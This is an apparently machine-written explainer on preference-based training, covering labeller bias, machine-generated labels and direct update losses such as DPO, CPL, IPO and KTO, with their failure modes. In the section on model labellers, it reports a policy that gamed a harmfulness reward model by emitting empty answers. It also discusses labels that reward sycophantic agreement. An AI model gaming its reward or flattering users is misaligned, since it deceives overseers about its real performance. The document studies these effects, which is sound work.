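P(choose left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(left) − r(right) + b)))

With b = 0.4, people choose the left clip 60 percent of the time when the two are equally good. If the newer policy's clip always appears on the left, the effect of b can't be told apart from a real improvement. Randomising the sides prevents this and makes the bias visible, since without bias people would choose each side about half the time. In 1,000 randomised comparisons the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a 60 percent share for the left would clearly show bias. Showing a pair in both orders and averaging the two log-odds of choosing a given clip cancels b exactly.

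*Fatigue* may make people answer faster, favour one side more, and contradict their earlier choices more often as a session goes on. Scattering a few questions with obvious answers through the session helps measure this. A random click is right half the time, so a person who gets 90 percent of these questions right is probably clicking at random on about 20 percent of them. Shorter sessions help, as does leaving out answers from the part of the session where accuracy drops.

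The timing of labels also affects training. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors worked at uneven rates, which may have concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations. The hopping robot learned irregularly because one person departed from the labeling schedule.

### Labels from other models

Much recent work on language models has replaced the human labeller with another model. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, contains machine-scored responses to a large set of prompts. According to *SP^2DPO* (2026), the common two-response version of UltraFeedback takes the response with the highest overall score as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) has a large language model rate each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The model rates each response independently, so a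 response's position in a pair cannot affect its rating.

Some researchers label pairs by a fixed rule instead of judging each one. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), researchers always preferred the response from a model with 3 billion parameters to the one from a model with 1.5 billion. Labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o matched this rule on 80.5 percent of pairs, and training on those labels instead gave similar results on most tests.

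For the open language models described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI combined this method with pairs judged by a GPT model. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the preference data for the instruction-following version contains 259,786 pairs. Almost half of them (124,942) come from delta learning, so neither a person nor a model chose between the two responses. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning version has its own preference data. Training on it raised the score on a coding test from 75.8 to 81.9 percent and lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 83.9 to 80.6 percent.

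The rule may not work everywhere. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested various pairs of models and found average gains of only 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points in four settings. In a fifth, with a small Olmo 2 model and the prompts intended for it, the average fell by 0.1 points.

A model labeller also makes more systematic mistakes than a tired person does, and the policy can learn to exploit them. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, a reward model built to detect harmful text supplied the labels. The policy's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters to zero, while its win rate according to that reward model rose above 70 percent. Reading a few answers would have revealed the problem, which could not be seen from the win rate alone.

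Another useful check is to count how often responses with a particular trait win. In the Olmo 3 data, some pairs contain one response that agrees with a view in the prompt and one that does not. The agreeing response won 34 percent of these pairs overall and 87 percent when the view was true, so the labels favor agreement mainly when the view is true.

### Turning live scores into pairs

A person can also score the policy's behaviour as it happens instead of stopping to compare clips. But people's standards change. Early on, they may praise a policy for exploring, then give the same behaviour a lower score ten minutes later because they now expect the policy to reach the goal. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined live scores from 50 people who each watched three video games for five or ten minutes. They found cases where the same person gave very different scores to nearly identical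 clips from different times.

Their solution is to compare scores only if they are close together in time. The scores run from −1 to 1, and ten consecutive ones cover five seconds, during which the person's standard should hardly change. Every two clips in this window form a preference pair, and the clip with the higher score is preferred. If the scores differ by less than 5 percent of the range, the pair counts as a tie. On the full range, scores of 0.60 and 0.65 would tie, while 0.2 and 0.6 would produce a preference. Each window yields 45 pairs, although, as with InstructGPT's rankings, these are far from 45 independent judgments. The pairs then train a reward model, which guides the policy after the person has left.

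With feedback from the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests, training the reward model on pairs worked better in all three games than training it to predict the raw scores. Removing either the time window or the allowance for ties made the results worse. With feedback from all 50 people, training on pairs did slightly worse than training on raw scores in the game where the player searches for treasure.

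Ji and Chen then trained a separate reward model for each person and had all 50 models vote on every pair, using the share of votes as the label. This gave the best results with either group of people, and in the two more complex games it beat rewards designed by experts. Using the share of votes also worked better than using only the majority's choice. Training one reward model on everyone's data did worse in the two complex games, probably because people gave conflicting labels to similar clips.

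### Fresh pairs or a fixed dataset

As the policy improves, old comparisons show behaviour that it no longer produces. Christiano and colleagues, whose Pong player had learned to rally endlessly from labels gathered only at the start, kept collecting them throughout training. For the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy. After T steps, the rate of new questions was proportional to

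2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

so it had halved after two million steps and fallen to a quarter after six million. In the Atari games, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels. Ouyang and colleagues updated their data less, and most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

A direct preference update can use a fixed dataset, which takes fewer resources, or pairs sampled from the current policy. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two over two rounds of DPO on three language models. The same preference model labelled both kinds of pairs, so only the responses differed. The table shows percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

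| Training | Llama-3 (8B) | Zephyr (7B) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| One round, fixed pairs | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| One round, fresh pairs | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Two rounds, both fixed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Fixed pairs, then fresh | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

Fresh pairs were better for Llama-3 from the start, and two rounds of them took it to 44.5 percent. Zephyr did better with fixed pairs first and fresh ones second, while Phi-2 got worse with fresh pairs in both rows. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because a policy first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and only later benefits from high-quality examples close to its own behaviour. A weak policy's own responses may be neither varied nor high-quality.

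A small share of fresh responses may be enough. Pan and colleagues mixed responses from the current policy into a fixed dataset as rejected answers. When these responses made up 10 percent of the data, the win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 percent if the preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 percent if they were poor. Raising the share to 20 percent brought no further gain.

Pairs in a fixed dataset can also be discarded as they go out of date. Before each pass through the data, Morimura and colleagues have the policy answer every prompt again and use a reward model to compare the new answer with the preferred one in the dataset. If the new answer scores higher, they discard the pair, because training on it would move the policy towards a worse answer than it can already give. When this removes a large share of the dataset, it is probably time to collect new comparisons.

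## Updating the policy directly from preference pairs

A preference pair doesn't specify how far to move the policy's probabilities, so a direct update needs a loss function that does. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the DPO loss from the objective used in reinforcement learning with a reward model.

### The goal behind DPO

Let x be a prompt, y a response and r(x, y) its reward. The reference policy π₀ is a frozen copy of the language model, usually taken after it has learned to imitate good responses. To stop the policy drifting towards responses that the reward model can't grade reliably, the usual goal subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

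maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

E is the average over the policy's own responses. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, and is unrelated to the rationality coefficient, which is also written β.

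This problem has an exact solution. Putting both terms under one average turns the goal into

−β E[log(π(y | x) / (π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))]

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by their sum, Z(x), makes it one:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then equals −β KL(π ‖ π\*) + β log Z(x). The last term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is π\*.

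For example, suppose the reference policy chooses response A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, and B's reward is 1 higher than A's. The best policy chooses B 40 percent of the time at β = 1, 65 percent at β = 0.5 and more than 99.9 percent at β = 0.1.

With two responses, Z(x) is easy to compute. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Nobody can add up that many terms. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by solving the formula for the reward:

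r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains is the *log-ratio gap*, which measures how much the policy has shifted towards the preferred response y⁺ and away from the rejected response y⁻ since it left the reference policy:

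g = log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))

Training replaces the unknown π\* with the policy being trained, and looks for the policy that makes the recorded preferences most probable. With the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, the DPO loss for one pair is

loss = −log logistic(βg)

This is the ordinary loss for a Bradley-Terry reward model, except that the policy's own probabilities define the reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function takes this form after a shift that depends only on the prompt. Such a shift changes neither the preferences nor the best policy, so defining the reward this way loses no generality. Azar and colleagues add that DPO and the two-stage method have the same ideal solution even if people don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided that some finite reward fits their choices best. With limited data and real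 networks, the two methods can still produce different policies.

### One pair, step by step

The gradient of the loss shows what a training step does:

gradient = −β logistic(−βg) × [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)]

The gradient, written ∇, is the direction of change in the network's parameters that increases a quantity fastest. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, which pushes the preferred response's probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor β logistic(−βg) scales this push.

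Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −115. The gap measures only changes from the reference, and the policy starts as a copy of it, so the gap starts at 0 even though the rejected answer is about 150 times as probable. The loss is then −log 0.5, or 0.693, and the weight is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05.

Suppose the log-probabilities are −110 and −125 after some training. The preferred answer has gained 10 and the rejected one has lost 10, so the gap is 20 and βg is 2. The last row below shows a policy that has moved in the opposite direction.

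| | log π(y⁺) | log π(y⁻) | Gap g | Predicted preference for y⁺ | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | −120 | −115 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| After learning the preference | −110 | −125 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.012 |
| After moving the wrong way | −130 | −105 | −20 | 0.12 | 2.127 | 0.088 |

The weight shrinks as the policy learns a pair, so pairs it still gets wrong have more influence on training. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting a language model could degenerate. But the weight never reaches zero, and the loss depends only on the gap, so the loss would also be 0.127 if the two log-probabilities had fallen to −125 and −140.

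A gap of 20 multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 485 million. If each answer has 200 tokens, each token's probability needs to change by only about 5 percent. In a takeover pair with a single steering action on each side, the whole change falls on those two actions, so a β that works for text may be far too small for driving.

In the original experiments, a model with 6 billion parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. When people compared the two methods' summaries, they chose DPO's 58 percent of the time. The models were small by today's standards, but the results showed that one supervised loss could replace a much more demanding procedure. According to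 *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the classic procedure keeps four models in memory during reinforcement learning, while DPO needs two.

### Behaviour over many steps

DPO treats a whole response as one action, but a driving clip contains many states and actions, and two clips usually begin in different states. Hejna and colleagues derived Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) for this case from the assumption that people prefer the clip with less regret. A clip's regret is the negative of the sum of its *advantages*, where the advantage of action a in state s is A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s).

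To connect the advantage to the policy, CPL borrows from *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*. In this version of reinforcement learning, the policy earns r(s, a) − α log π(a | s) at each step. The extra term is a bonus for keeping its choices varied, and α sets its size. In any one state, the best policy then maximises

E[Q\*(s, a)] − α E[log π(a | s)]

This is DPO's goal with Q\* in place of the reward, α in place of β and no reference policy. It has the same kind of solution:

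π\*(a | s) = exp(Q\*(s, a)/α) / Z(s)

In the DPO derivation, the highest value that the goal could reach was β log Z(x). Here it is α log Z(s). The highest value reachable from a state is also, by definition, V\*(s), which now includes the bonus for variety. So Z(s) equals exp(V\*(s)/α), and

A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s)

An action that the best policy takes half the time therefore has an advantage of −0.7α, and one that it takes one time in a thousand has an advantage of −6.9α. Putting this into the regret model gives a loss that contains only the policy:

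loss = −log logistic(α Σ⁺ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) − α Σ⁻ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ))

Σ⁺ is the sum over the preferred clip, and Σ⁻ is the sum over the rejected clip. Training is ordinary supervised learning on recorded clips, without a reward model or trial and error.

Suppose each clip lasts 64 steps, with α = 0.1 and γ = 1, and the policy's log-probability is on average 0.5 higher for the preferred clip's actions than for the rejected clip's. The sums differ by 32, so the policy's predicted probability of the preference is logistic(0.1 × 32), or 96 percent. Because γ = 1, the label pushes up the log-probabilities of all 64 actions in the preferred clip equally. If that clip includes a clumsy swerve, the label reinforces the swerve too, and only other comparisons can correct it.

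DPO needs both responses to answer the same prompt, because otherwise the two β log Z terms would not cancel. In CPL, the advantage already includes the normaliser V\*(s), so no terms need to cancel and the two clips can start in different states. Normalisation also removes the ambiguity in summed reward, because adding a constant to every log-probability would mean the probabilities no longer add up to 1.

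Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited preferences that follow the regret model, CPL recovers the best policy for the person's reward. With less data, CPL is guaranteed only to find a policy that is best for some reward, not necessarily the person's.

### Why the rejected clip counts for less

The loss only compares actions that appear in the data. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, where people compared only the first two and chose each equally often. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these answers perfectly, but so does one with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which mostly takes the action that nobody has judged.

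Their remedy is to multiply the rejected clip's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1:

loss = −log logistic(α Σ⁺ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) − λα Σ⁻ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ))

Raising the log-probabilities of both clips by the same amount now lowers the loss, so a policy that stays close to recorded behaviour has a lower loss. In the three-action example with α = 1 and λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second, whereas without λ it is 0.693 for both.

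The effect is easiest to see with steering. For the main robot experiments, Hejna and colleagues used policies that output one target action m, and took the log-probability of an action to be minus its squared distance from m. Suppose a one-step comparison prefers a steering value of 0.4 to a value of 0. Without λ, the difference between the log-probabilities is

m² − (m − 0.4)² = 0.8m − 0.16

This difference keeps growing as m increases, so the loss rewards steering ever harder, well past the action the person preferred. With λ = 0.5, the difference becomes 0.5m² − (m − 0.4)², which peaks at m = 0.8. That target is finite but still twice the preferred value. Pairs from similar states, or some cloning of the preferred actions, are needed to bring it closer to the preferred value.

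### How CPL did in its first tests

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. For each task, they recorded 2,500 runs from mediocre policies, whose success rates ranged from 16 to 60 percent, and cut them into 64-step clips. They computed each clip's regret using values from a policy trained to succeed every time, and used the regret to generate preference labels instead of asking people. The labels therefore followed CPL's assumption about preferences, which real people fit only loosely.

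The main competing method learned a reward model and then applied offline reinforcement learning, which uses only recorded data. With 20,000 clips and 10,000 comparisons, CPL beat all earlier methods on five of the six tasks when the policy received the exact positions of the arm and objects. From camera images, it did about as well as the main competing method. A second dataset had only 2,500 clips but included a comparison for every pair. There, CPL did better than the competing method on four of the six image tasks and tied on another. However, comparing every pair took about 3.1 million labels, far more than people could provide one at a time.

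Training from images took 10.2 hours for CPL and 16.5 for the competing method, and CPL's network had less than a quarter as many parameters. All scores came from the best stretch of training. Finding that stretch requires running the policy repeatedly, which is easy in a simulator but difficult on a real robot.

Hejna and colleagues also tested CPL with human preferences on simulated walking and hopping. Since each dataset had only 100 or 500 labels, they first trained a model to predict the person's choices and used it to label many more pairs. CPL beat the main rival on three of the four datasets, including by 109 points to 89 on one hopping dataset, but lost by 48 to 72 on one walking dataset. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the single person who labelled this walking dataset applied fixed rules instead of judging how good the actions were.

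### Dropping the reference policy

DPO runs every response through two networks, the policy and its frozen copy. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, point out that this doubles both memory and processing time. With a fixed dataset, engineers can reduce the cost by computing the reference policy's log-probabilities once and storing them. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) removes it altogether by assuming a reference policy that makes all responses equally likely. The two reference terms then cancel, and the loss becomes

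loss = −log logistic(β log π(y⁺ | x) − β log π(y⁻ | x)) − log π(y⁺ | x)

The first part is the *preference term*. The second is behaviour cloning on the preferred response, which keeps the policy near good text, since there is no reference policy to constrain it.

Xu and colleagues justify the change with a theorem. If the reference policy were ideal, meaning that it exactly matched the distribution of preferred responses, CPO's preference term would be an upper bound on the DPO loss plus a constant, so reducing the term would lower the bound. But DPO normally uses the starting model as its reference, so the theorem doesn't show that CPO approximates DPO in practice.

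The two losses can also weight the same pair quite differently. Suppose the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, and each extra token lowers its log-probability by 1. At β = 0.1, DPO starts with a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.05, as it does for every pair. CPO's preference term starts at 5.0 with a weight of 0.099 because the preferred answer is longer.

Xu and colleagues developed CPO for translation. For each sentence, they collected translations from a human, GPT-4 and their own 13-billion-parameter model, then used two automatic scoring models to pick the best and worst as a training pair. After training on 22,000 examples, with only 0.1 percent of its parameters adjusted, their model scored as well as GPT-4 or better. The scores may overstate the improvement, since two of the three scoring models in the main comparison had also chosen the training pairs. Researchers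 have since applied CPO to other tasks. *InPars+* (2025), for example, uses it to train a model that writes search queries.

The translation work also found that, for translations into English, one scoring model rated the system's output above the human translation 73 percent of the time, and the other did so 60 percent of the time. This matters for any method that treats a person's version as the better one.

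CPO's preference term also turns up in CPL. If each clip is a single step, and both start from the same state s, the sums in the CPL loss shrink to one term each. Counting that step as time zero, so that the discount disappears, leaves

−log logistic(α log π(a⁺ | s) − α log π(a⁻ | s))

This is exactly the preference term if the state is the prompt, the action is the response and α is renamed β. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is also a one-step case if a penalty for leaving a reference policy replaces the bonus for variety. Cai and colleagues' takeover pairs have the same one-step form, so the losses developed for pairs of answers apply to pairs of steering commands without a new derivation.

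### Giving the gap a limit

When everyone prefers the same response, DPO keeps widening the gap for as long as training continues, and no value of β can hold the policy near the reference. Azar and colleagues trace this to the goal itself. In place of the reward, they maximise the probability that a response beats a typical alternative, and charge a price τ for leaving the reference policy. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be these probabilities for the two responses. The best policy then satisfies

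g = (p⁺ − p⁻)/τ

Probabilities stay between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 1/τ. In practice p⁺ and p⁻ are unknown and there is only a label for each pair. Azar and colleagues show that it is enough to enter each pair twice, with a target gap of 1/τ in the recorded order and 0 in the reverse order. Averaging the two gives the loss of Identity Preference Optimization (IPO):

loss = (g − 1/(2τ))²

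At τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5. In the worked example, where the gap has reached 20, DPO would still increase it, while IPO would reduce it.

Suppose the reference policy picks answers A and B equally often and everyone prefers A. DPO eventually chooses A every time, whatever the value of β. IPO settles at choosing A 62 percent of the time for τ = 1 and 99.3 percent for τ = 0.1, so the penalty for moving away from the reference policy still works. Azar and colleagues confirmed this behaviour in experiments with three or four possible responses. These experiments show how the loss works, but not whether it produces a better language model.

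Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, limit the gap with a hinge, a loss that falls in a straight line and then stays at zero:

loss = max(0, δ − log π(y⁺ | x) + log π(y⁻ | x)) − c log π(y′ | x)

δ is the margin, in log-probability, by which the preferred response should lead. The last term, with weight c, trains the policy to imitate a target response y′, which keeps the policy close to the starting model without a second network. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, so a pair stops contributing to the hinge part once the preferred response is 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. In the worked example, the hinge part starts at 6, because the preferred answer is 5 behind and should be 1 ahead. Its gradient with respect to the log-probability gap stays constant until the preferred answer has gained 6 on the rejected one.

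Zhao and colleagues trained on 64,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. In the simplest version, which used these pairs directly, the summaries kept getting longer as training went on. Summaries from the checkpoint they selected averaged 41 words, up from 24 before preference training. A second version sampled eight new summaries of each post and used an 11-billion-parameter ranking model to pair them up. In 66 percent of comparisons, people preferred its summaries to those of a model almost eight times as large that was trained with reinforcement learning. Part of that lead came from length, since the two models did about equally well on summaries of similar length. The second version also isn't a purely direct update, because the ranking model had to be trained separately.

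### Learning from single labels

All these losses need someone to compare two behaviours, whereas KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) works from single good-or-bad labels. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, compare the response's log-ratio, ℓ = log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), with a reference point z₀:

loss for a good response = w₊ [1 − logistic(β(ℓ − z₀))]

loss for a bad response = w₋ [1 − logistic(β(z₀ − ℓ))]

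The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, which measures how far the policy has moved on average. If the policy makes a good response more probable through a crude change that affects everything, z₀ also rises and the loss hardly improves. To reduce the loss further, the policy has to learn what distinguishes the good response from others.

Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling new responses at every step. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. This estimate is biased but takes little compute. Training treats it as a constant, so no gradient flows through it.

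The weights w₊ and w₋ correct for unequal numbers of good and bad responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the good responses' total weight is 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With ten bad responses for every good one and w₋ = 1, w₊ would be between 10 and 15.

DPO gives its largest weights to the pairs that the policy has most wrong, whereas KTO pushes less on a response the further its log-ratio is from the reference point, in either direction. At β = 0.1 and equal weights of 1, the push falls from 0.025 at the reference point to about 0.010 when the log-ratio is 20 away. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that examples the policy has badly wrong are often mislabelled, so it helps to ignore them. They acknowledge that KTO may also ignore examples that are difficult but correct.

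To compare KTO with DPO, the researchers split each preference pair into one good and one bad response. KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, KTO scored 53.5 percent on school mathematics problems and DPO scored 40.0. KTO still scored 50.0 when trained on only one response per prompt, which removed every pair and half the data. A version of KTO without the reference policy scored 47.5. On tests of general knowledge and programming, however, KTO and DPO were less than one point apart. Later work has applied KTO beyond chat; *MR-Align* (2025), for example, uses it to make reasoning models more factual.

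The same idea extends to behaviour over many steps. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) train simulated robots on comparisons of how well two clips did the task and on a safe or unsafe label for each clip. For the safety labels, they take the discounted sum of β log(π/π₀) over a clip's steps, subtract the average of this sum across the recorded clips, and use the result in place of β(ℓ − z₀) in a KTO-style loss. For the comparisons, they use CPL with a reference policy, and treat the safety loss as a constraint on the policy. They report safe policies with high rewards, and better results than methods that had access to the true rewards and safety costs.

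### What each method needs

The choice between these losses depends first on the form of the data. DPO and IPO require both behaviours to start from the same state, because the normalisers cancel only in that case. CPO is derived from DPO and has the same requirement, although its formula can also be read as one-step CPL, which would allow different states if the labels compared regret instead of reward. SLiC-HF is designed to compare two responses to the same prompt.

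| Method | Shape of the loss | Paired data | Reference policy | Same starting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | logistic, on the log-ratio gap | yes | yes | yes |
| CPL | logistic, on summed log-probabilities | yes | no, though one variant adds it | no |
| CPO | logistic, plus cloning of the preferred response | yes | no | yes |
| IPO | squared, with a target gap of 1/(2τ) | yes | yes | yes |
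| SLiC-HF | hinge with margin δ, plus cloning of a target response | yes | no | yes |
| KTO | logistic, relative to a reference point | no, only good or bad labels | yes, though a weaker version omits it | no |

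## How direct preference updates go wrong

A direct preference update can reach a very low loss and still leave the policy worse than before. The loss measures only how far the policy has separated the two behaviours in each recorded pair, not how likely the preferred behaviour is in absolute terms or how the policy behaves in situations the comparisons don't cover.

### When the preferred behaviour becomes less likely

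DPO can reduce its loss while making the preferred response less likely. Suppose the reference policy gives both responses in a pair a log-probability of −10. After some DPO training with β = 0.1, the policy gives the preferred response −12 and the rejected one −30. The log-ratio gap g is then −2 − (−20) = 18, so βg is 1.8 and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.153. But the policy now produces the preferred response only about one-seventh as often as it did before training.

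When both responses in a pair lose probability, that probability goes to responses outside the pair, because probabilities add up to 1. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *likelihood displacement* for a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the training loss also falls. The displacement is benign if the probability goes to equally good responses, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

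The simplest experiment used a single prompt, which stated an opinion and asked the model to say in one word whether it agreed. When OLMo-1B, a small open language model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as a lower-case "yes" took its place.

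The cause is how a language model scores words. It turns the prompt into a vector h, and a word's score is the inner product of h with that word's vector. A DPO step moves h in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the vectors have two coordinates, one for agreement and one for emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−1.2, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). The step then points towards (0.2, −1), which changes the score of "Never" by −1.24, "No" by −0.2 and "Yes" by +0.2. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on "No", because the subtraction cancels most of what the two negative words have in common. Training also adjusts the vectors of "No" and "Never", which helps "No", so the result depends on which effect is larger.

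For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. With h⁺ as the sum of these vectors over the tokens of the preferred response, and h⁻ as the same sum for the rejected one, the score is

CHES = ⟨h⁺, h⁻⟩ − ‖h⁺‖²

CHES stands for centered hidden embedding similarity, and a higher score predicts more displacement. The researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained on five sets of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. The preferred responses became more likely in the lowest-scoring set and much less likely in the highest-scoring one, and ranking the sets by displacement gave the same order as ranking them by score. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, a measure earlier researchers had suggested, did not predict displacement.

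Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to train them to refuse more, using pairs of the models' own responses. In over 70 percent of the pairs both responses were refusals, so the models were mostly learning to prefer one refusal to another. Their refusal rates fell instead, from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. Displacement may usually be harmless in ordinary instruction following, where DPO often improves results.

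A second explanation concerns the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO loss fits two different goals equally well. One penalises changes to all responses, and the other penalises only changes to responses in the data. If t is a response's probability divided by its probability under the reference policy, the penalty on each response is proportional to t log t, which is smallest at t = 0.37 rather than at t = 1, where the two probabilities are equal. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, the best policies under the narrower goal therefore cut both recorded responses to 37 percent of their original probability or less.

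Pipano and colleagues' SquaredPO loss replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which is smallest at t = 1. In effect, each response gets its own β, which rises as the response loses probability. For the preferred response in the worked example, β would rise from 0.1 to 0.74. They tested the loss by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries. Preferred responses still became less likely, but by less than under DPO. Among the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data, the share that kept losing it in each of the next three passes was 99.63 percent under DPO and 4.21 percent under SquaredPO.

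The clearest sign of displacement is that the preferred response's log-probability falls below its starting value, which may happen late in training. In *ACPO* (2026), which trained models that take both images and text, the preferred response's log-ratio rose at first under DPO and declined markedly only after step 1,000. An asymmetric constraint that put most of the pressure on the rejected response kept the preferred response's log-ratio steady.

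Takeover pairs could also be prone to displacement, since a small steering correction produces a preferred action and a rejected action that are similar. The evidence for displacement so far comes from language models.

### Why a supervised term helps

A common remedy is to add a behaviour cloning term for the preferred response, −c log π(y⁺ | x), to the preference loss. In the worked example, training lowers the preference loss by 0.54 but raises the cloning term by 2c, so the total loss increases if c is above 0.27. The policy could reach the same gap by leaving the preferred response's log-probability at −10 and lowering the rejected response's to −28. That would give the same preference loss with a lower cloning term.

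The cloning term also limits the probability of responses that appear in no pair, because raising the probability of the preferred response leaves less for all the others. Its weight stays at c even after the policy has learned the preference, while the DPO weight on the pair shrinks, from 0.05 to 0.014 at a gap of 18. With c = 1, the cloning weight is then about 70 times the DPO weight, so training becomes mostly imitation, including of any flaws in the preferred responses.

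In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, a cloning term prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals further. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when more pairs were kept. Filtering suits machine-labelled pairs better than takeovers, where discarding 85 percent of the data would waste a great deal of human effort. Cai and colleagues tested their driving method without the cloning term.

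### Labels that leave no doubt

DPO fits the log-odds of the labels. If a share p of the labels for a pair favour the preferred response, the loss is smallest at

g = log(p / (1 − p)) / β

At β = 0.1, the best gap is 14 if 80 percent of labels agree, 46 if 99 percent agree, and infinite if all of them do. It is therefore infinite for any pair with only one label. Azar and colleagues explain that in the two-stage method, a regularized reward model underfits unanimous labels, so its rewards stay finite and the penalty for leaving the reference policy still constrains the trained policy.

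This overfitting shows when the margin βg keeps growing on the training pairs after accuracy on held-out pairs has stopped improving. Early stopping limits the damage, and so do softer labels. Giving the preferred response a weight of 0.95 and the rejected one 0.05 limits the optimal gap to 29. IPO sets a finite target for the gap directly, though this doesn't guarantee a better policy. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten preference methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. IPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.4 percent, compared with 25.1 percent for DPO. Razin and colleagues also found likelihood displacement with IPO, so limiting the gap doesn't ensure that the preferred response stays likely.

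### Over-optimisation away from the data

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that one DPO step raises a response's probability if the response wins more often than the policy's own probabilities imply, and lowers it if the response wins less often. A response that appears in no pair receives no signal, but in a neural network its probability still changes because all responses share the same parameters, and nothing in the data corrects the change. The result is *over-optimisation*, in which the loss keeps improving while the policy's output gets worse.

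Pipano and colleagues measured this by comparing each trained model's summaries with those of the model it started from. They also tested χPO, which adds a term that raises the penalty for large increases in a response's probability. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and the table gives win rates in percent.

| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
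| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

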